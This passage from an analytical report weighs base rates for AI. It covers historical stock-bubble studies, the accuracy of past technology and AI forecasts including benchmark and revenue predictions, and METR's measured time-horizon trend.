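| Goetzmann | A stock market doubles in a year, after inflation | It halves within five years | 17% |
| Greenwood and colleagues | A US industry's shares double in two years and far outpace the market | They fall by at least 40% within two years | 53% |
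| Warren and Gildea | A technology that needs a physical buildout attracts a boom | Share prices collapse, by a median of 58% | About 75% |

Some of the difference is expected, because a whole market includes many industries and they seldom all collapse together. A market is therefore less likely to halve than a single industry is to fall by 40%. AI could belong to any of these classes, and a forecaster who picks the first will estimate a much lower risk of a crash than one who picks the last.

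The middle figure is probably the best starting point for AI shares. Greenwood and colleagues used numerical thresholds, so anyone with the price data can check which industries qualify and include those that kept rising. Gildea's class looks more like AI, but deciding what counted as a boom in the 1790s or the 1890s takes more judgment. A historian may be more likely to notice a price rise and call it a boom if a collapse followed, which would push up the measured rate of collapse.

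### Deutsche Bank's five warning signs

Analysts at Deutsche Bank studied 19 technologies from more than 200 years, including railways, electricity and semiconductors. Cailian Press's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes their main results. Shares tied to general-purpose information technologies made most of their gains early, beating the market by a median of about 10% to 28% a year in the first five years. Their lead over the market usually peaked about 5.4 years after launch. Between the fifth and tenth years, shares tied to the median technology lost half of that lead.

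The analysts count AI's age from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which would put a typical peak in the spring of 2028. This estimate depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model released in 2020, would put the peak in late 2025. Counting from the invention of the transformer in June 2017 would put it in November 2022, and investors who sold then would have missed large gains.

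The bank also looked for five signs that trading in a technology's shares had peaked. One uses the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. "Leading shares" in the table are those of companies at the forefront of the technology.

| Warning sign | Present for AI |
|---|---|
| Leading shares have doubled in two years | Yes |
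| They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% over the same period | Yes |
| CAPE is more than 1.5 times its 20-year average | Yes |
| An index that gives more weight to larger leading companies has beaten an equally weighted one by 25% in two years | No |
| The number of leading shares has doubled in three years | No |

In past cycles with three signs, the median drawdown, meaning the fall from a price's peak to its later low, was 67%.

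All three signs now present mainly reflect a large rise in prices, so a count of three out of five exaggerates the evidence. Shares that double in two years will beat the rest of the market by 50% unless the rest has also done very well, and higher prices directly raise CAPE.

A drawdown is also hard to apply in advance because nobody knows when prices have peaked. If AI shares doubled again and then fell by 67%, someone who bought today would lose 34%. AI shares had fallen sharply by late November, and if they had already peaked, a 67% drawdown would include their losses since the peak.

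The bank's analysts are cautious about when a shakeout might come. They say a recession or a shortage of funding usually set off earlier ones, and they expect neither soon. They also see almost no bankruptcies or forced mergers among AI companies. But a crash could do unusual damage because AI-related shares make up about 30% of the combined value of the 100 largest US companies, down from 37% in 2025. Among the technologies the bank studied, only railways had a larger share, at nearly 80%.

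### A bubble index from 170 years of journalism

Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge used a large language model to look for bubbles in about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*, as Wilkins (2026) describes in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The model flagged about 468,000 articles that substantively discussed financial markets and scored each for signs of speculation. The researchers then fed the scores into three statistical models that weighted them differently.

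*AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports three models' estimates of the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026. One estimate was 97%, and the other two were about 40%. None of these figures is the chance of an imminent crash. London Business School's own announcement, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), makes that distinction easy to miss.

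The researchers checked the index against 22 known bubbles in ten countries. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish news report, explains that the index was higher during a bubble than in a normal month in 74% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%. For the dot-com bubble alone, the figure was 94%. (Wilkins gives the 94% as the probability that there was a dot-com bubble, which seems to be a misreading.)

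Bayes' rule shows how far apart the models' estimates are. If one month in ten belongs to a bubble, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Raising the probability to 40% would then take evidence six times as likely in a bubble month as in a normal one, and raising it to 97% would take evidence about 290 times as likely. Twenty-two bubbles are too few to estimate such an extreme ratio reliably. The articles also end in 2013, so the reading for AI comes from extending the index beyond the archive.

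The journalists warned of collapse far too often. *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026) quotes the *Financial Times* as saying that the articles implied, on average, about a 20% chance of a major collapse within six months, and never less than 12%. The true frequency was 5.7%, less than half the lowest monthly figure, according to *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), from the Chinese finance site CFi.CN.

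*The Economist* printed some kind of bubble warning in every month of the 170 years, so investors could not have used the warnings alone to decide when to sell. The index instead measures whether the warnings are more intense than usual. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) reports that crashes followed whenever the index passed 40% to 50%, but a sample of 22 bubbles can contain only a few such cases. The index improves forecasts modestly, reducing the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11%, according to CFi.CN. If a typical forecast missed by 20 percentage points, it would miss by about 18 with the index.

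### Few independent cases

Counting each industry separately makes a sample of technology booms look larger than it is. Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample counts aviation and broadcast radio as two technologies, but the crash of 1929 ended both booms. Shares in online shops, telecom companies and chip makers also fell together in 2000.

A base rate can be much less certain when price rises in different industries belong to the same market boom. If the 40 price rises in *Bubbles for Fama* were independent, a standard 95% margin of error would put the true chance of a crash between 37% and 68%. If they came from only ten separate booms, with the industries in each rising and falling together, the range would widen to between about 22% and 83%. Ten is a hypothetical figure, but the true number of separate booms is certainly below 40.

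The studies also share cases. Deutsche Bank's 19 technologies include railways, and the 22 bubbles in the *Economist* study include the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom. When several studies conclude that AI shares look dangerous, their conclusions rest partly on what happened to the same few groups of investors.

Hindsight causes a different problem. Deutsche Bank's five signs use thresholds such as a doubling in two years and 1.5 times a 20-year average. With only 19 histories, an analyst can usually find some thresholds that would have worked. To test thresholds fairly, the analyst would need to choose them first and then apply them to unfamiliar booms, but major new technologies are too rare to provide many. Quinn (2021), a historian of bubbles, says that identifying a bubble is never as easy as it looks afterward, though analysts can still use history to decide which warning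 signs to look for.

Some of these researchers also work in the investment business. Deutsche Bank earns money from investors who trade, and Warren and Gildea's publisher sells a separate briefing on the AI economy to professionals. The direction of any bias is unclear, since a bank could profit from either optimism or alarm. But striking numbers attract clients more easily than vague ones, which may help explain why the 67% and 58% figures come with so little information about their uncertainty. Academics also want attention, as the title of the London Business School paper suggests.

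### How prices can rise and fall without irrational investors

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), the economists Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi show how sensible investors could produce both a boom and a bust around a technology that succeeds, so a crash does not prove that investors were foolish.

When a technology is new, only a few small companies depend on it. If it fails, most people's jobs and savings are safe, so investors with money in many industries will hold the shares without demanding much extra return for the risk. Good results then lead them to expect higher profits, and prices rise. If the results stay good, the whole economy starts to adopt the technology. A disappointment would now hurt nearly everyone, and investors can no longer protect themselves by owning other shares, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the same profits.

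A simple formula for the price of a share that pays out the same profit every year forever shows the effect:

price = expected yearly profit / required yearly return

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $5 a share each year and require a return of 5%. The share is worth $100. Good news doubles the expected profit to $10, and the price rises to $200. Then the technology spreads, the required return rises to 10%, and further good news raises the expected profit to $12. The share is now worth $120, 40% below its peak, even though investors expect more profit than they did at the peak. Greenwood and colleagues would count a fall of this size as a crash if it happened within two years.

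Investors could not have avoided the fall in share prices by selling at the top, because nobody knew beforehand that the technology would spread so widely. The fall looks predictable in hindsight because historians usually study technologies that did spread. Early news about many other technologies was bad, and they never had a boom.

High prices can also make sense when most companies will fail. Suppose ten startups each have a one in ten chance of being worth $1,000 a share and will otherwise be worth nothing. A fair price for each share is $100. If one startup succeeds, people who bought only the other nine lose everything, but someone who bought one share of each breaks even. Goldfarb and Kirsch object that this kind of argument cannot explain why bubbles are more likely when novices are buying.

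Even an overpriced share can attract rational buyers. Economists split its price into a part that future profits justify and a bubble part that depends on selling to someone else later. If investors require a return of 10% a year and the bubble part has a 20% chance of vanishing each year, it must grow by 37.5% in every year it survives, because 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1. A buyer who knew all this could still consider the share worth holding, so we would expect prices to rise rapidly even if everybody understood the danger.

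Other economists think investors make systematic mistakes. *Diagnostic Bubbles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) describes investors who learn about an asset's value but put too much weight on the outcomes that recent news has made more likely. Several good reports in a row push these investors' expectations too high, and the price falls when later results are merely good.

It is hard to decide between these explanations using price data. Wang and Chen explain that calling a share overpriced requires a model of what it should cost, and that model may be wrong. They conclude that some parts of the AI industry, such as privately owned model developers with very high valuations, show signs of a bubble, while the largest suppliers of chips and computing have strong revenue. The most useful part of Pástor and Veronesi's account for a forecaster is that AI's success could cause AI shares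 to fall, so a large fall is not always bad news about the technology.

### Why these samples give no base rate for capability

These studies measure share prices and, for the *Economist* index, the tone of the financial press, but not capability. Broadcast radio and FM radio both worked, but only broadcast radio had a bubble. An engineer therefore could not use a list of technologies whose shares crashed to identify which ones had met their performance targets.

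The researchers' choice of cases makes the gap worse. Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample of 58 innovations includes only those that turned out to be important, so it excludes technologies that never worked. Deutsche Bank's analysts likewise chose successes such as railways, electricity and semiconductors. These two samples alone would put the success rate for capability close to 100%, which is no more informative about AI than the perfect record of general-purpose technologies. The *Economist* study includes the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis, which involved no new technology.

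Deutsche Bank's analysts warn that AI shares could be late in their cycle while the technology is still at an early stage. They see no reason why an aging share boom would stop AI from transforming productivity.

To calculate a base rate for capability, a researcher would need to know what developers said each technology would do and by what date, and what tests later found. The record would have to include technologies that failed, but it would not need share prices.

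## How accurate forecasts of technology and of AI have been

Several researchers have checked how many old technology forecasts came true. Most of these records mix capability with adoption, but they come closer to a base rate for capability than share prices do. They also help test the common suspicion that technology forecasters lean toward hype.

### A list from 1967

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% passed, meaning that their average grade was "Okay", the second best, or higher, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

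Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these 100 innovations would arrive by 2000. This leaves unclear how likely they thought each innovation was, but they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would take an even-money bet, give or take a factor of five. Odds of 5 to 1 in favor are a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each of the first 100 was likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

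*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than half in any other field. The experts who graded the forecasts gave some of their best grades to those about satellite television and the business use of computers, and some of their worst to those about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggested that forecasters did better on computers because computers had already been getting cheaper and more powerful for years, so forecasters could extend the trend.

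### Larger reviews

Other researchers have checked larger or more varied samples of forecasts. Fye and colleagues studied why some forecasts are more accurate than others in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Mullins, a coauthor of that paper, later did a similar study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory studied what writers in the 1990s had expected armies to have by 2020.

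| Review | Technology forecasts checked | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Experts judged that the innovation had arrived | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 128, all for 10 years ahead or more | The event happened close to the predicted date | 37% |
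| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives the figure of 310 and reports that a 2012 extension of the project checked 1,055 forecasts.

Fye and Mullins counted a forecast as "close" if it missed by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, while one made in 1970 for 2000 had from 1991 to 2009. The wider window for longer forecasts may explain why Mullins found almost the same success rate for forecasts of ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%) across all subjects, not just technology. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a steep drop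 after ten years. The samples may account for the difference, since Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigor. Brundage (2015) notes in *Modeling Progress in AI* that the 2012 extension also found that short-term forecasts did better.

Mullins found that forecasters who extended numerical trends were right 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those who relied on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, and half of the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA report. Without the NASA report, the trend forecasts were right only about 37% of the time. In Fye and colleagues' sample, by contrast, experts were the best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were the best at predicting when.

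Both reviews found that forecasters' dates were too late about as often as too early. This may not rule out a general lean toward hype, because the comparison leaves out the worst cases, forecasts of events that never happened. Mullins measured error as the number of years between the predicted and actual dates, and such events have no actual date. A forecast that people would hibernate by 2000 would therefore count as a failure but not as too early.

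The Army study's success rate of 76% is much higher largely because of how forecasts were scored. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it had arrived 15 years earlier and no army had bought many. They did not require adoption because armies often buy new equipment only when they need it for a war, so adoption would depend more on politics than on technology. The 76% therefore mostly measures capability. It may also be generous, because all ten assessors were senior civilian scientists with the US Army, and the researchers removed conditions such as "if research goes well" from the original statements and did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list having predicted them. Like Albright, they found that forecasts about information did best, averaging 0.87 for sensors, computing and communications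 against 0.65 for weapons, armor and vehicles.

None of these rates is a reliable base rate for technology forecasts in general. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that old forecasts are often too vague to score and seldom come with probabilities. One forecast from 1964 promised a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet could make that true in several decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Success rates also depend on how hard the questions are, since anyone can get a perfect score with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion.

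### Dates for human-level AI

No forecast of when human-level AI will arrive can be scored as correct yet, but many of the predicted dates have passed. The earliest expert survey Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. Machines with adult human intelligence were expected within 20 years by 27% of them, in 20 to 50 years by 32% and in more than 50 years by 42% (the total is 101% because of rounding). The roughly 59% who chose the first two periods, which ended by 2022, were too optimistic.

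The survey also shows that famous quotations can misrepresent what a field expected. Simon and Minsky had predicted major advances within a generation, but nearly three quarters of the scientists surveyed in 1972 expected to wait more than 20 years.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away, which seems to support critics' joke that it is always 20 years away. But the predictions are not all independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The futurists presumably influenced one another, so similar dates from a dozen of them may reflect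 little more than one opinion.

Forecasts in recent surveys have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task, while those surveyed a year later gave 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor moved further, from 2164 to 2116.

The 69-year gap between the two dates in the later survey is hard to take literally, because a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But for both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, which can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

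The wording was the same in both surveys, so it can't explain why the dates moved. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. One large revision may only reflect a surprising year, but repeated revisions in the same direction would suggest the forecasts were biased toward slow progress.

Forecasts of AGI also depend on how it is defined. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most of the panel's members would agree that AGI existed. To qualify, a system had to beat nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, 2050 as the most likely midpoint (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

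### Forecasts that have come due since 2021

Benchmarks, standard tests of AI models' abilities, give forecasters much faster feedback. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. His research group had created one of the benchmarks, MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best program then scored 6.9%.

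The other recent projects had different kinds of forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions). The institute later set up the expert panel. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

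| Forecast made | Question | Forecast | Outcome | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| 2021 | MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Too low |
| 2021 | Recognizing actions in videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Too low |
| 2021 | Recognizing images altered to fool the program, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too high |
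| 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | It did, in July 2025 | Too low |
| About January 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| About January 2025 | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| About January 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
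| About January 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| About January 2025 | RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |

The MATH result was the most surprising. According to Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed high to him. He also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate forecast. The 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

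The size of the error was partly due to luck, because a new model's score of 50.3% came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The forecasters would have looked much better if it had come out a day later. *AI forecasting two years in* records that the following year's scores on MATH and MMLU fell well within Steinhardt's updated forecast, so at least one surprised forecaster had learned from the first year.

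The tournament's forecasters also gave low odds to the scores that models later achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Across these three benchmarks and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). Superforecasters seem to have adjusted since then. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

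The people who answered AI Digest's survey did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes their median forecasts as mostly right. Their largest miss was on Cybench, partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would reveal how well their models could hack. They had an advantage over the tournament's forecasters because they were forecasting only about a year ahead. Many were enthusiasts, so their accuracy doesn't show that AI researchers in general had stopped underestimating progress.

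The expert panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro by a wide margin, but the test had few problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, though not all the same one. Together they had solved three, and on so short a test, two more correct answers can look like a large jump.

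AI is also progressing faster than the panel forecast on longer tasks. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of an Anthropic model. A researcher who forecast time horizons in mid-January thought by early March that the forecast was clearly too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*).

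### Forecasts of jobs and revenue

The best-known forecast that overestimated AI progress came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis.

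Hinton's forecast combined a claim about capability with advice about jobs. Even if a program had read every scan better than a doctor by 2021, hospitals would still have needed people to carry out procedures, discuss results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* compares such predictions to an inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers, who would have mistaken the visible part of a writer's job for all of it. Most companies' dates for self-driving cars were also too early, but in that case the capability itself was late.

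Revenue is a rough measure of adoption because it reflects how much customers are willing to pay, and forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated it. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast would still have been only $19.2 billion if respondents had tripled that figure, as the more optimistic ones might have done.

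Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted very fast AI progress. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* finds that AI met the essay's benchmark forecasts, but that revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year the essay had sketched. The most generous estimate of actual revenue, from March 2026, was about $60 billion.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and others, a group that many people considered extreme, published the scenario *AI 2027*, which overestimated the overall pace of progress in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the group's own review, put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions for that year at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. However, the scenario underestimated revenue, according to a reply on the blog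 Second Thoughts.

People who expect AI to change society quickly can also overestimate how much other people will notice. AI Digest's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

### Limits that models passed

Skeptics have also been wrong, though few of them gave a date or a test by which their predictions could be checked. When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do, but a model solved half of them soon afterward.

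The essay on overconfident technologists called prediction "the one thing" deep learning is "really bad at". Its authors later added that they meant social outcomes such as crime and job performance, for which complex programs had hardly improved on simple statistics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) shows that large language models can now read the plan for an economic study, predict the size of its effect with small errors, and judge well how uncertain their forecasts are. The paper adds that AI has done better than people at forecasting geopolitical events. These results refute the claim that deep learning is bad at prediction in general. The narrower claim about social outcomes may still be true, because predicting the average effect of a training program is different from predicting whether one person will keep a job.

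Some predictions about what a technology will not do are hard to score, even when the forecaster tries to be fair. The researcher behind Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the researcher first thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

### Do the errors depend on the outcome?

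The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. A stronger claim is that forecasters usually underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and overestimate how fast AI will be deployed.

The evidence supports the first half fairly well. The table contains 11 capability forecasts, and the tournament's questions on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY bring the total to 14. Ten were too low, two were too high and two were about right. MATH and MMLU each appear twice, so there are only 12 separate tests, with eight forecasts too low and two too high. If errors were equally likely in both directions, there would be only about a 5% chance that at least eight of the ten misses were too low. But progress in language models drove most of these results, so the tests were not independent and the 5% figure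 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The second half is much less certain. Hinton's forecast, the self-driving dates, the 1989 sales forecasts for expert systems and the revenue forecast in *Situational Awareness* were all too high or too early. The revenue forecasts in AI Digest's survey and *AI 2027* were too low. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially when some of them are famous because they failed. Muehlhauser observes that people tend to list a few brilliant successes if they think long-range forecasting works, and a few terrible failures if they think it doesn't. A fair sample would include forecasts that are rarely quoted, such as those of the many radiologists and hospital managers who expected little to change by 2021.

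The benchmark and deployment forecasts also came from different people. Most of the benchmark forecasts came from contests and surveys whose participants had good reason to be accurate, while many of the deployment forecasts came from founders and researchers with a technology to promote. If promoters had forecast the benchmarks, they might have erred in the opposite direction.

Unresolved questions can make progress look faster than it was. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers when the institute analyzed them. A question about when AI will win Olympiad gold closes as soon as AI wins it, but stays open if AI keeps failing. Early results therefore include a larger share of the surprisingly fast advances than of the surprisingly slow ones. The same problem affects the expert panel's question about LiveCodeBench Pro.

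Benchmark scores also tend to rise quickly because researchers like to build tests that current models fail but the next few might pass. A test on which every model scores zero for ten years is of little use to them. Rapid gains on such tests overstate how fast AI is improving at everything else. Forecasters could still have anticipated these gains, since they knew which tests they were forecasting and could have looked up how quickly scores usually rise. One reader of Steinhardt's results mentioned an earlier language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as the best score on MATH made.

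The tournament offers a better comparison because the same people forecast several technologies. They underestimated AI's benchmark scores but were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 600,000. The machines removed about 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. So these forecasters were not cautious about technology in general. The carbon removal result fits the idea that deployment is slower than people expect, since companies must build and pay for large machines, but these are only two questions about one industry.

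Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. This was partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

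## Measured trends in AI capability

Forecasts that extend a trend have their own reference class, which is technologies whose cost or performance people have measured for many years. The forecaster takes the rate of improvement from the technology's own record and uses the other cases only to judge how far to trust that rate, so forecasters have less need to argue over whether AI is more like railways or blockchain.

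### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula,

cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first and b measures how quickly the makers learn. If b is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.8. A part that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

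Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips. In its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = c × e^(−μt)

where c is the starting cost, t is the time in years and μ is the yearly rate of decline. The two laws are hard to tell apart while production is booming. If Q grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with μ equal to b × g. They disagree when production stops growing. Wright's law then predicts slower improvement, while Moore's law predicts no change.

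Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies. They made forecasts from earlier dates in each record, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with the actual costs. Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and the errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast.

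Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow and checked the answer against 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of cost falls at a steady average rate, with a random bump each year. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, has a typical error of

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical bump. The first term under the root comes from the bumps that will happen during the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, a mistake that builds up every year. With seven years of data, a five-year forecast has about 2.7 times the error of a one-year forecast. If one-year forecasts typically miss by a factor of 1.2, five-year forecasts miss by about 1.6. With only two years of data, the error at five years is about 40% larger again.

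Both samples include only technologies that people made for long enough to leave a cost record. They are good evidence of how steadily a working technology improves, but they can't show how often a new one fails to work. They also measure cost, whereas the best-known trend in AI measures the difficulty of the tasks AI can do.

### AI's time horizon

At the evaluator METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

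P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is four hours and s is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for four hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

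Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since grown faster, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. Those two figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's estimate of 3.6.

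The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks and had to add harder ones. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, however, the long tasks are harder than their completion times indicate, and the doubling time would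 change too. This possible bias has not been tested.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may also not always add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is close to regular, so recent growth in time horizons was not made easier in this way.

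### Extending the trend from 27 hours

If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every d months, then after n months it will be

27 × 2^(n/d)

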